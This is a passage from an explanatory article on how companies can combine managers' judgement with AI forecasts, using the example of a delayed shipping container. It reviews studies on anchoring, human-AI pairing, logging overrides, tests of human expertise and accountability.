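| Dollar–rouble exchange rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| All except the hash rate | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Across all six questions, the careful assistant reduced errors by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, which was not a significant difference. This is surprising because the overconfident assistant's own forecasts were worse on every question. It forecast almost six times the true number of migrants.

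Much of this result comes from one question, about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, which is the number of calculations the network performs each second. In the units of the question, the answer is an enormous number, and many people guessed far too low. Some may have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin in dollars. The typical forecast from people with the overconfident assistant was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups, which happened to bring it closer to the truth. Without this question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, and the difference was significant. Schoenegger and colleagues find this version of the result plausible, but they decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test.

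Even then, the overconfident assistant helped. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder, but Xu and colleagues point out that the trial does not show why the assistant helped. It may simply have given people a better number than their own guess. Most people have no idea how many commercial flights take off in a day, so their guesses can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The assistant's forecast was 46% too high, which is poor but much better than a wild guess. This kind of help would be of little use to a logistics manager who already knows roughly how long a voyage takes.

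The trial also provides little evidence about the harm that overconfidence does, because participants gave only a single best guess for each quantity. Overconfidence shows in probabilities that are too extreme and ranges that are too narrow. The choice between waiting for the container and booking the flight depends on a probability, so an assistant that gives 95% when it should give 70% could seriously mislead someone making that choice.

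The clearest sign of anchoring is in the group forecasts. Without the hash-rate question, the error of the median forecast was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the careful assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The median was worse with the overconfident assistant even though the people using it were individually more accurate than the control group. The assistant probably pushed many of them in the same direction, so their errors no longer cancelled out. This evidence is also fragile, because the same group had the most accurate median when the hash-rate question was included. But *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice also made individuals more accurate and harmed the crowd's performance.

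Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how much using one improves people's forecasts, although Schoenegger and colleagues doubt that the weak chatbot made much difference. The trial also didn't test whether people with an assistant beat the assistant's own forecasts, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to involve the manager at all.

### Whether the pair beats its better member

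*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collects 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. The tasks ranged well beyond forecasting, and in over 95% of cases a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

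Human-AI pairs did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64. Hedges' *g* is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual performance, so the average pair did better than about 74% of people working without AI. But on average, pairs did worse than the better member working alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The average combines two very different results. Pairs did better than either member alone when the human was the better forecaster of the two (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

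One experiment used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. People would also have scored 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest, so choosing when to trust it gave them no visible advantage over choosing at random. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 90%. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have scored at most 81%, so these people must have been able to tell which answers to trust.

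For forecasts of a quantity, another explanation requires no such skill. If the manager in the demand example always moved 35% of the way towards the model, her revised forecasts would have errors of 11.0, much better than her original 15 but worse than the model's 10. If her errors were 10 and the model's 15, the same habit would give errors of 9.1, better than either alone. A person who always gives advice about a third of the weight will therefore gain from a weaker model but miss some of the benefit of a stronger one. Even if the manager gave the model 45% of the weight, as people did with the algorithm in the photograph experiment, her errors in the first case would be 10.2, still slightly worse than the model's 10.

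The effect of pairing people with AI also depended on the task. It was negative when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), which is closer to forecasting than creating text or images is. Creative tasks showed a gain of 0.19, though this could be chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but the pattern has persisted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on a small and possibly unusual part of the research. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and people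 checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Explanations were associated with better human performance this time, but not necessarily because they helped people spot mistakes. If the AI is usually more accurate than the person, anything that persuades people to follow it more will raise their scores.

These results give a company less reason to rely on a person's revisions as models improve. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to chess, where a human partner could still improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004 but then stopped being useful. When a model forecasts better than the manager, the evidence suggests that letting her revise its forecast freely will usually make it less accurate, unless she has information the model lacks.

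### The Polymarket pilot

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) studied how individuals use a model. Ming recruited 78 people in Berkeley, California, and put them in 26 teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and the other 14 each had one of four language models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten questions from a set of 30 on the prediction market Polymarket, and then each member entered a forecast. The models also answered all 30 questions alone.

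Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI into three groups by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always answers 50% scores 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the model to check a guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
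| The four models alone, on average | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.6, a little better than people without it and far worse than the models. This fits the meta-analyses, but the average combines three very different results. The nine who used the model to check a guess did worse than the 25 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question, although their confidence interval (20.6 to 42.7) includes 25. According to Ming, they used the model to settle on their own view instead of challenging it.

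The paper's summary overstates how well people did. It says that people who deferred to the model matched it, but they scored 10.4 (lower is better), while even the weakest model scored 7.1 alone. They may have done worse because they changed the model's answers, phrased their questions badly or drew harder questions. The summary also says that the best group matched or even beat the market, but that group scored 3.8, slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The nine best people did beat all four models, the strongest of which scored 4.6, but anyone could have done better still by copying the market price.

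Ming rightly calls the study a pilot. Nobody assigned people to a way of working, so the nine successful ones may have been better forecasters to begin with. Sorting people afterwards also makes it easy to mistake noise for a pattern. The data have oddities as well. Ming excluded one participant for a Brier score below zero, which is impossible. The scores of people without AI had a standard deviation of less than 1 point, which Ming acknowledges is low. Each of them forecast only ten questions, so luck alone would normally spread their scores much more widely.

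The pilot also measured personality and intelligence. Among people with AI, those better at seeing things from another person's perspective made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32, p = 0.04), while intelligence made no clear difference. Because the pilot tested several traits on 42 people, this one result is too weak to justify choosing forecasters by personality test.

### Writing down a forecast first

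The simplest way for a manager to guard against anchoring is to write down her forecast before she sees the model's. The company then has an independent forecast, and can later check how much she changed it after seeing the model's and whether the change made it more accurate.

Writing down a first guess does not make the forecaster good at revising it. Logg and colleagues' participants all wrote one down, and they still moved less than halfway towards nearly perfect advice. In the pilot, the people who came with a guess and used the model to check it had the worst scores. This is another reason for the company to calculate the combined forecast itself instead of asking her to revise hers.

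If she handles 30 shipments a week and spends five minutes on each, this takes her two and a half hours, even though the model's number would have been good enough for most of them. The company can limit this work to shipments where a plausible change in the forecast would change the decision.

Ming tried a stricter version with 30 other people, who used a small language model that asked questions and refused to give answers. Nine of them (30%) reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% in the main study, but the difference could easily be chance. Those who would otherwise have copied an answer scored 14.9, no better than people without AI, and users rated the experience 1 or 2 out of 10.

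### Limited freedom to adjust

People who refuse to use an imperfect model may accept it if they can change it, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, across three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts.

This can help a lot where nobody would otherwise use the model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms to forecast. Those that did made fewer errors, though better-run firms may also be more likely to use algorithms.

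This freedom reduces accuracy somewhat, but limiting the size of changes keeps the loss small. If the model's 70% is exactly right and the manager may move it by at most ten percentage points, her change adds no more than 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected Brier score, whereas replacing it with her own 40% would add 0.09. But the limit also blocks the most important changes. When the port agent warns her about the crane drivers, the forecast should fall to 22%, but a ten-point limit would stop it at 60%, the break-even point. The limit should therefore apply only to changes without a documented reason.

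Letting people adjust the model's forecast slightly also conflicts with the earlier advice to refuse small adjustments. Which rule is better depends on whether people have a choice about using the model. If the company can make the model's forecast the default and people will respect that, it has no need to win their cooperation by allowing changes that look harmless. If they would otherwise ignore the model and use a private spreadsheet, letting them change the forecast by a few points is a small concession.

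### Feedback on past accuracy

Showing people a model's results one at a time can make them trust it less, because each result gives them another mistake to remember. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 studies, participants saw the model's error after each forecast, and that feedback made them less willing to use it.

A summary that compares the manager's errors with the model's over many cases might work better. "The model's typical error was 10 units and yours was 15" is harder to dismiss than a list of weeks in which sometimes the model was closer and sometimes the manager was. The studies did not test such a summary, so the company should check whether it changes what people do. A summary of only a dozen cases could also lead the manager to trust the less accurate forecaster.

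### Training people in where the model is strong

To decide whether to trust the model on a particular shipment, the manager needs to know how accurate it is on that kind of shipment. She can't learn this from an overall score. The company could show her, for example, that the model does well on ordinary winter sailings and badly on ships that change port on the way. It could then let the model handle the ordinary sailings alone and ask her only about the others.

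The evidence for dividing the work this way is promising but limited. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did significantly better, both against people alone and against the better member. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

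Intuition is a poor guide to what the training should say. Chakravorti and colleagues cite a large retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues in which automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon short, while human involvement improved accuracy in stable conditions with a long horizon. This is nearly the reverse of the intuitive approach, which leaves stable conditions to the model and uncertain ones to people. They also cite a study that found human judgement essential in rare situations. The company therefore has to find out from its own records where the model is strong, but splitting a few hundred shipments into several kinds leaves few cases of each.

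The lessons also go out of date. If the vendor replaces the language model in June, the manager may still distrust its forecasts for diverted ships when the new version handles them well, or trust its forecasts for winter sailings when they have become worse. Each major update therefore means testing the model again and retraining the people who use it.

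## Keeping score of overrides and revising the rule

To learn whether the manager's overrides help, the company has to know what each forecast would have been without them. If it saves only the final forecast, the 22% that went into the production plan, nobody can work out later whether she improved on the model. For every shipment, it should therefore record the model's forecast, the one the manager wrote down before seeing the model's, and the final one.

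| Shipment | Model | Manager, before seeing the model | Final | Reason for the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 22% | Port agent expects a walkout | Late |
| B | 85% | 90% | 85% | No change | On time |
| C | 60% | 45% | 50% | Ship left two days late | On time |
| D | 75% | Missing | 75% | No change | On time |

Comparing the final forecasts with the model's shows whether the overrides helped. The override improved the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.05 on shipment A but worsened it from 0.16 to 0.25 on shipment C. Comparing the manager's first forecasts with the model's shows which is better alone. The company can also use these two columns to score rules it has never tried, such as taking a plain average of the two forecasts.

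The log should include shipments where the manager left the model's forecast unchanged, or it will cover only the cases where she disagreed. She forgot to write down a first forecast for shipment D, and nobody should fill it in afterwards. *Human judgment* describes hindsight bias, the tendency to believe later that one's forecasts were more accurate than they were. The software should record the time, the model version and the date of the data in each entry, then lock it.

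### Forecast value added

Forecast value added is how much one step of a forecasting process changes accuracy. For an override, it is the model's Brier score minus the final forecast's, so a positive number means the override helped. Suppose the manager has overridden the model's forecasts for 200 shipments. In 40 cases somebody had reported a disruption, such as a strike, and the other 160 were ordinary sailings.

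| Kind of shipment | Number | Model | Manager's first forecast | Final | Value added by the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported disruption | 40 | 0.300 | 0.230 | 0.210 | +0.090 |
| Ordinary sailing | 160 | 0.180 | 0.230 | 0.200 | −0.020 |
| All | 200 | 0.204 | 0.230 | 0.202 | +0.002 |

The overrides helped a lot with disruptions but made forecasts worse on ordinary sailings, so overall they seem to make no difference. Small routine changes also did harm at the four companies that Fildes and colleagues studied. If she had changed only the 40 disrupted shipments, the overall score would have been 0.186.

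The company can score the other steps in the same way. If 65% of these shipments arrived on time, a forecast of 65% for each would have scored about 0.228, so the model improved on the base rate by about 0.024. Each step also takes time. In *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting*, an account of practice at Google, Olavson recommends weighing the hours people spend on a forecast against the money a better forecast would save. At 20 minutes each, the 160 overrides on ordinary sailings took 53 hours and made the forecasts worse.

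The log can also reveal a consistent bias in forecasts of quantities. *Human judgment* describes Theil's correction, which fits a straight line to past forecasts and actual demand. If the line is demand = 20 + 0.8 × forecast, a new forecast of 250 units becomes 220. There is some evidence that the correction improves judgemental forecasts, but a forecaster's bias can change with experience, and people who know about the correction may try to counteract it.

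### How many cases it takes

The company subtracts the final forecast's Brier score from the model's on each question, then calculates the average difference, *d*, and the standard deviation of the differences, *s*. The number of questions it needs is about

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the scores differ by 0.03 on average with a standard deviation of 0.15, the company needs about 200 questions, which takes seven weeks at 30 shipments a week. For a difference of 0.01, it needs about 1,760, which takes more than a year. It will take longer if many of the containers share a ship.

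Large overrides are much easier to judge than small ones. When an override changes a forecast by *c*, the difference between the two forecasts' Brier scores has a standard deviation of about 2*c*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the true chance of the event. Suppose the true chance is 70% and the manager's final forecasts always match it. Detecting the improvement takes about 75 cases if she moves each forecast by 30 percentage points, but about 2,600 if she moves each one by five. A company will therefore rarely find out whether its small overrides help, which is another reason to discourage them.

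Even the results in the table are less certain than they look. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for disrupted shipments and 0.15 for ordinary ones, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.003 to 0.183 and from −0.043 to 0.003. Both intervals include zero, but earlier research found effects in the same directions, so the company could reasonably allow overrides only for disruptions while it collects more cases.

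Whoever analyses the log should choose the kinds of shipment to test and the date of the analysis in advance. Even if overrides made no difference, testing 20 separate kinds of shipment at the 5% level would give a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. Checking the log every week and stopping at the first significant result also produces too many false alarms.

### Testing whether the manager knows something extra

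Forecast value added measures how well the manager used her information, but she may have useful information and use it badly. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that can detect such information even when the person is less accurate than the model.

The company first finds pairs of past shipments that have the same model inputs, such as two December sailings with the same carrier and port. Suppose the manager gave one shipment an 80% chance of arriving on time and the other a 40% chance, and the first arrived on time but the second was late. Her average Brier score for the pair is 0.10. If the company swaps her two forecasts, the average rises to 0.50.

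She might have been lucky with a single pair, so the test uses many. A computer tosses a coin for each pair, swaps the two forecasts if it lands heads, and then recalculates her average score over all the pairs. It repeats this 1,000 times. If she knows nothing beyond what the model takes in, it shouldn't matter which of two matching shipments gets which forecast, and her real score will probably fall near the middle of the shuffled scores. If only ten of the 1,000 shuffled scores are as good as her real one, the p-value is about 1%, and she probably knew something the model didn't.

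Alur, Laine and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They compared doctors' decisions about whom to admit to hospital with a standard risk score based on nine facts about each patient. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within 30 days. The doctors were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a risk score above 2 would have been right 66% of the time, though it would have caught 97% of the serious cases, compared with the doctors' 99%.

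The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in two. The other swaps changed nothing because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, the 44 pairs would have split about evenly. The p-value for the actual split was below 0.001. The doctors could have asked, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which the risk score leaves out. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061, so real expertise can easily go undetected in a small log.

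The company can also pair shipments that received the same forecast from the model. The test then shows whether the manager adds anything to this model, though a better model might extract the same information from the same data. Pairs should match closely, because otherwise she may be responding to a difference that the model also takes into account. Close matches are hard to find when the model has many inputs. The test also doesn't cover forecasts that influence the outcome. If she phones the carrier whenever a shipment worries her, and the carrier then hurries, her forecasts of delay will look wrong because she acted on them.

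*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test to people who act on their predictions. The researchers studied five advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged struggling students. The advisers logged 5,269 meetings, ticked the interventions they had used on a list of 20, such as recommending career counselling, and sometimes added comments. For five interventions, the choice of student was related to later results in a way that the recorded data did not explain. If the researchers tested all 20, chance alone would produce about one such finding. They also prove that such records cannot establish that an adviser chose well, because nobody sees what would have happened without the intervention. The comments helped explain what the advisers might have known, including students' money troubles and personal circumstances. The company can likewise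 use the manager's written reasons to identify information to add to its model.

### Letting software choose who forecasts

If the manager knows something extra about some shipments, software could learn which ones to send to her. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a system that makes predictions and also decides when to pass a case to a person. Ideally, it passes on a case whenever the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. To learn this rule, the system needs the inputs, the outcome and the person's own prediction for each past case. If the log contained the manager's forecasts only for difficult shipments, the system could not learn how well she does on easy ones.

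Training both parts together helps because the model can then specialise in the cases that the person won't handle. In one experiment with 2,000 training images, the combined system classified 70.1% of new images correctly, compared with 62.3% for a system that estimated the model's and the expert's reliability separately. But the "expert" was a program that always classified five of the ten types of image correctly and guessed at the rest. Most of the paper's experts were simulations like this, and a manager's strengths are unlikely to be so neatly divided.

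A test with real people had much less success. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers from more than 420 people and from GPT-5-mini to questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending questions to people or the model according to their confidence raised this to 69.3%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points. The model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in finding those questions. The participants were ordinary online recruits, and none of the tasks was forecasting, so specialists with private information might add more.

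Sometimes it is also better to combine a person's judgement with the model's prediction than to hand them the whole case. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for groups of cases that models can't tell apart and use human judgement to improve the prediction within each group. In one example, eight leading algorithms checked 500 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. All eight reported one in 148 of the patients, and the published percentages imply that they were right about 106 and wrong about 42. The three radiologists were right about 107, 97 and 107 of these patients, so replacing the algorithms with a radiologist would have gained almost nothing.

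The radiologists' opinions were still informative. Of the patients one radiologist thought had a collapsed lung, 79% had one, compared with 49% of those the radiologist thought did not. These probabilities are more useful than giving all 148 patients the same 72%. Similarly, the company could take all the shipments its model gives about 70% and check how often they arrived on time when the manager was more optimistic and when she was less so. This works only if the relationship is stable, and Alur, Raghavan and Shah acknowledge that their method does not cover conditions that change over time.

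*Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for changing conditions that chooses between its own forecast and those of outside experts. It compares them by expected squared error, plus a fee for consulting an expert. In use, it sees only the forecasts of the experts it consults. It therefore learns from an archive of everyone's past forecasts how the experts' errors move together, and uses each new forecast to update its estimates for the experts it did not consult. On three real datasets, its combined error and fees were lower than those of the eight other methods tested. Its mathematical guarantees hold only if its model of the experts is accurate.

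A company with a few hundred shipments should start with a simpler rule, such as sending the manager every shipment with a reported disruption. It should also ask her to forecast a random tenth of the others. Otherwise, it won't find out whether she has become better than the model at forecasting those.

### Forecasts that nobody can score soon

A log of overrides is of little use when the outcome is many years away. In 2026, after some Silicon Valley philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, Alexander asked how likely it was that the American infection rate would halve by 2040. An AI system from FutureSearch gave 7%, one from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question.

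The wording matters because the number of colds could halve without halving the number of people who catch one. If people average two colds a year and colds occur at random, about 86% of people catch at least one. If the average falls to one, 63% still do. FutureSearch's system also flagged that the United States doesn't routinely count colds across the population, so it may be impossible to settle the question even in 2040.

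The close agreement suggests that the 7% was not a fluke of one run or a gross misreading, but it is only weak evidence that 7% is about right. All three forecasters could have started from the same idea that ambitious health projects usually fail, and overlooked the same breakthrough. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

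Byun and Wilder also show why this matters most when there are no scores. Suppose a person doesn't know how accurate an AI is but is sure it has at least some minimum of useful information. Using it cautiously is then guaranteed to help on average if the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or go in opposite directions. If the errors go the same way, the guarantee requires a more accurate AI or a less accurate person. Without outcomes, nobody can check whether either condition holds.

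Waiting until 2040 would hardly show which AI system was better, because a halving of infections is only about 1.26 times as likely under the 8.8% forecast as under the 7% forecast. Even if one of the forecasts were always exactly right, detecting the difference reliably would take about 7,000 independent questions with the same gap. Rare events are similarly hard to score, and a company would need at least 3,000 port-years of records to distinguish a 1% annual chance that a port closes from a 2% chance.

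It is better to ask related questions that resolve sooner. FutureSearch's system suggested forecasting a 25% reduction by 2035. A forecaster could also break the project into steps. Suppose the chance that a treatment works in a large trial by 2031 is 30%, the chance that it then gets approval in time is 60%, and the chance that enough people then use it is 40%. Multiplying these gives a forecast of 7.2%. If the trial succeeds, the forecast rises to 24%, and if it fails and there is no other treatment, the forecast falls to almost zero. The trial is a good indicator because its result would change the forecast substantially. The amount of money the project raises would be easier to track but is probably a weaker predictor of the number of colds in 2040. A good record on these nearer questions is some evidence of a forecaster's skill, but it doesn't prove that they can forecast 14 years ahead.

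The decision may not require a precise forecast. If a foundation could pay $10 million for a share of the project that would bring $500 million in benefits if it succeeded, it would break even at a 2% chance of success, so it should pay whether the chance is 5%, 7% or 10%. Because three similar forecasts can share an error, it should also consider a wider range, say 1% to 25%. At 1% the payment would not be worthwhile, so the foundation might fund a $1 million trial before committing the rest.

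Olavson describes a similar approach to Google's data centres, which take years to plan and build. Empty buildings cost Google much less than a shortage of computing capacity, so it plans for demand near the top of the forecast range. Olavson's team can produce several forecasts from different assumptions, such as revenue growth and past electricity use, and then check whether a plausible but unlikely scenario still falls inside the range. Discussing these scenarios can be useful even if nobody scores the forecast. Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that good scenario planning is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. They miss this if they only read an AI's number.

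### When to review the rule

The company should set regular review dates, perhaps twice a year, so that it doesn't rewrite the rule after every miss. A new model version from the vendor justifies an earlier review, because the old scores don't describe the new version. The company should run both versions on new shipments for a while, because the new one may have learned the outcomes of old shipments in training.

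A more accurate version of the model is not necessarily more useful to the manager. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that an AI can become more accurate by getting better at things the person already knows. Suppose the old version scored 0.200 alone and 0.180 in the best mix with the manager's forecasts, while the new one scores 0.190 and 0.184 (lower is better). A company that uses the model alone should switch, but one that combines the forecasts should keep the old version or look for a better way to combine them.

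The company should also review the rule when a data source changes, even if the model stays the same. If the port starts counting arrivals differently, the company should mark the date in the log and compare scores before and after it. A weight fitted before the change may no longer be right.

Eight weekly demand forecasts in a row that miss in the same direction would be a sensible alarm, but even an unbiased model has about a one-in-six chance of producing such a run within a year. A company that forecasts demand for 60 parts should therefore expect about ten false alarms a year. Someone should check the data and the model after each alarm, and change the rule only if they find a cause or the errors continue.

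### Who answers for the decision

A log records who changed a forecast, but someone still has to decide who should have the authority to change it. Olavson describes a time at Google when nobody was clearly responsible for forecasting how many new servers the company would need. Internal customers and the finance department had separate forecasts, which often differed by a factor of two. The teams that bought the parts had to guess which forecast to believe, and they risked being blamed for either a shortage or excess stock. Google ended up with high inventories and late deliveries.

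Google first planned to remove people from the process and rely on statistical forecasts, but it never did so because the forecasts were so uncertain that meeting its delivery targets would have required three times as much safety stock. Olavson now recommends that a group of decision-makers approve any difference between the statistical and the final forecast, and that they be accountable for the costs of forecasting both too high and too low. At Google the group includes the internal customers, who suffer most from shortages, and the finance department, which worries about excess capacity. They have to understand the reason for a large difference before they approve it. Olavson also thinks that data scientists shirk their responsibility if they just present several forecasts and let others choose.

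For the late container, one person should be responsible for the cost of both the $40,000 flight and the $100,000 stoppage, because someone who pays for only one has a reason to favour the other. The person to whom the logistics and production managers report could approve the rule and take responsibility for its results over many shipments. The logistics manager would answer for the facts behind her overrides, and whoever maintains the model would answer for its data.

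If she follows the rule and the ship is late, her manager should not blame her. Otherwise she will soon start doing whatever is easier to defend, either overriding the model to protect herself or following it even when she knows about a strike. A committee can't meet in the hour before the airline's deadline, so the rule should also name one person to make the final decision and a deputy for when that person is away.
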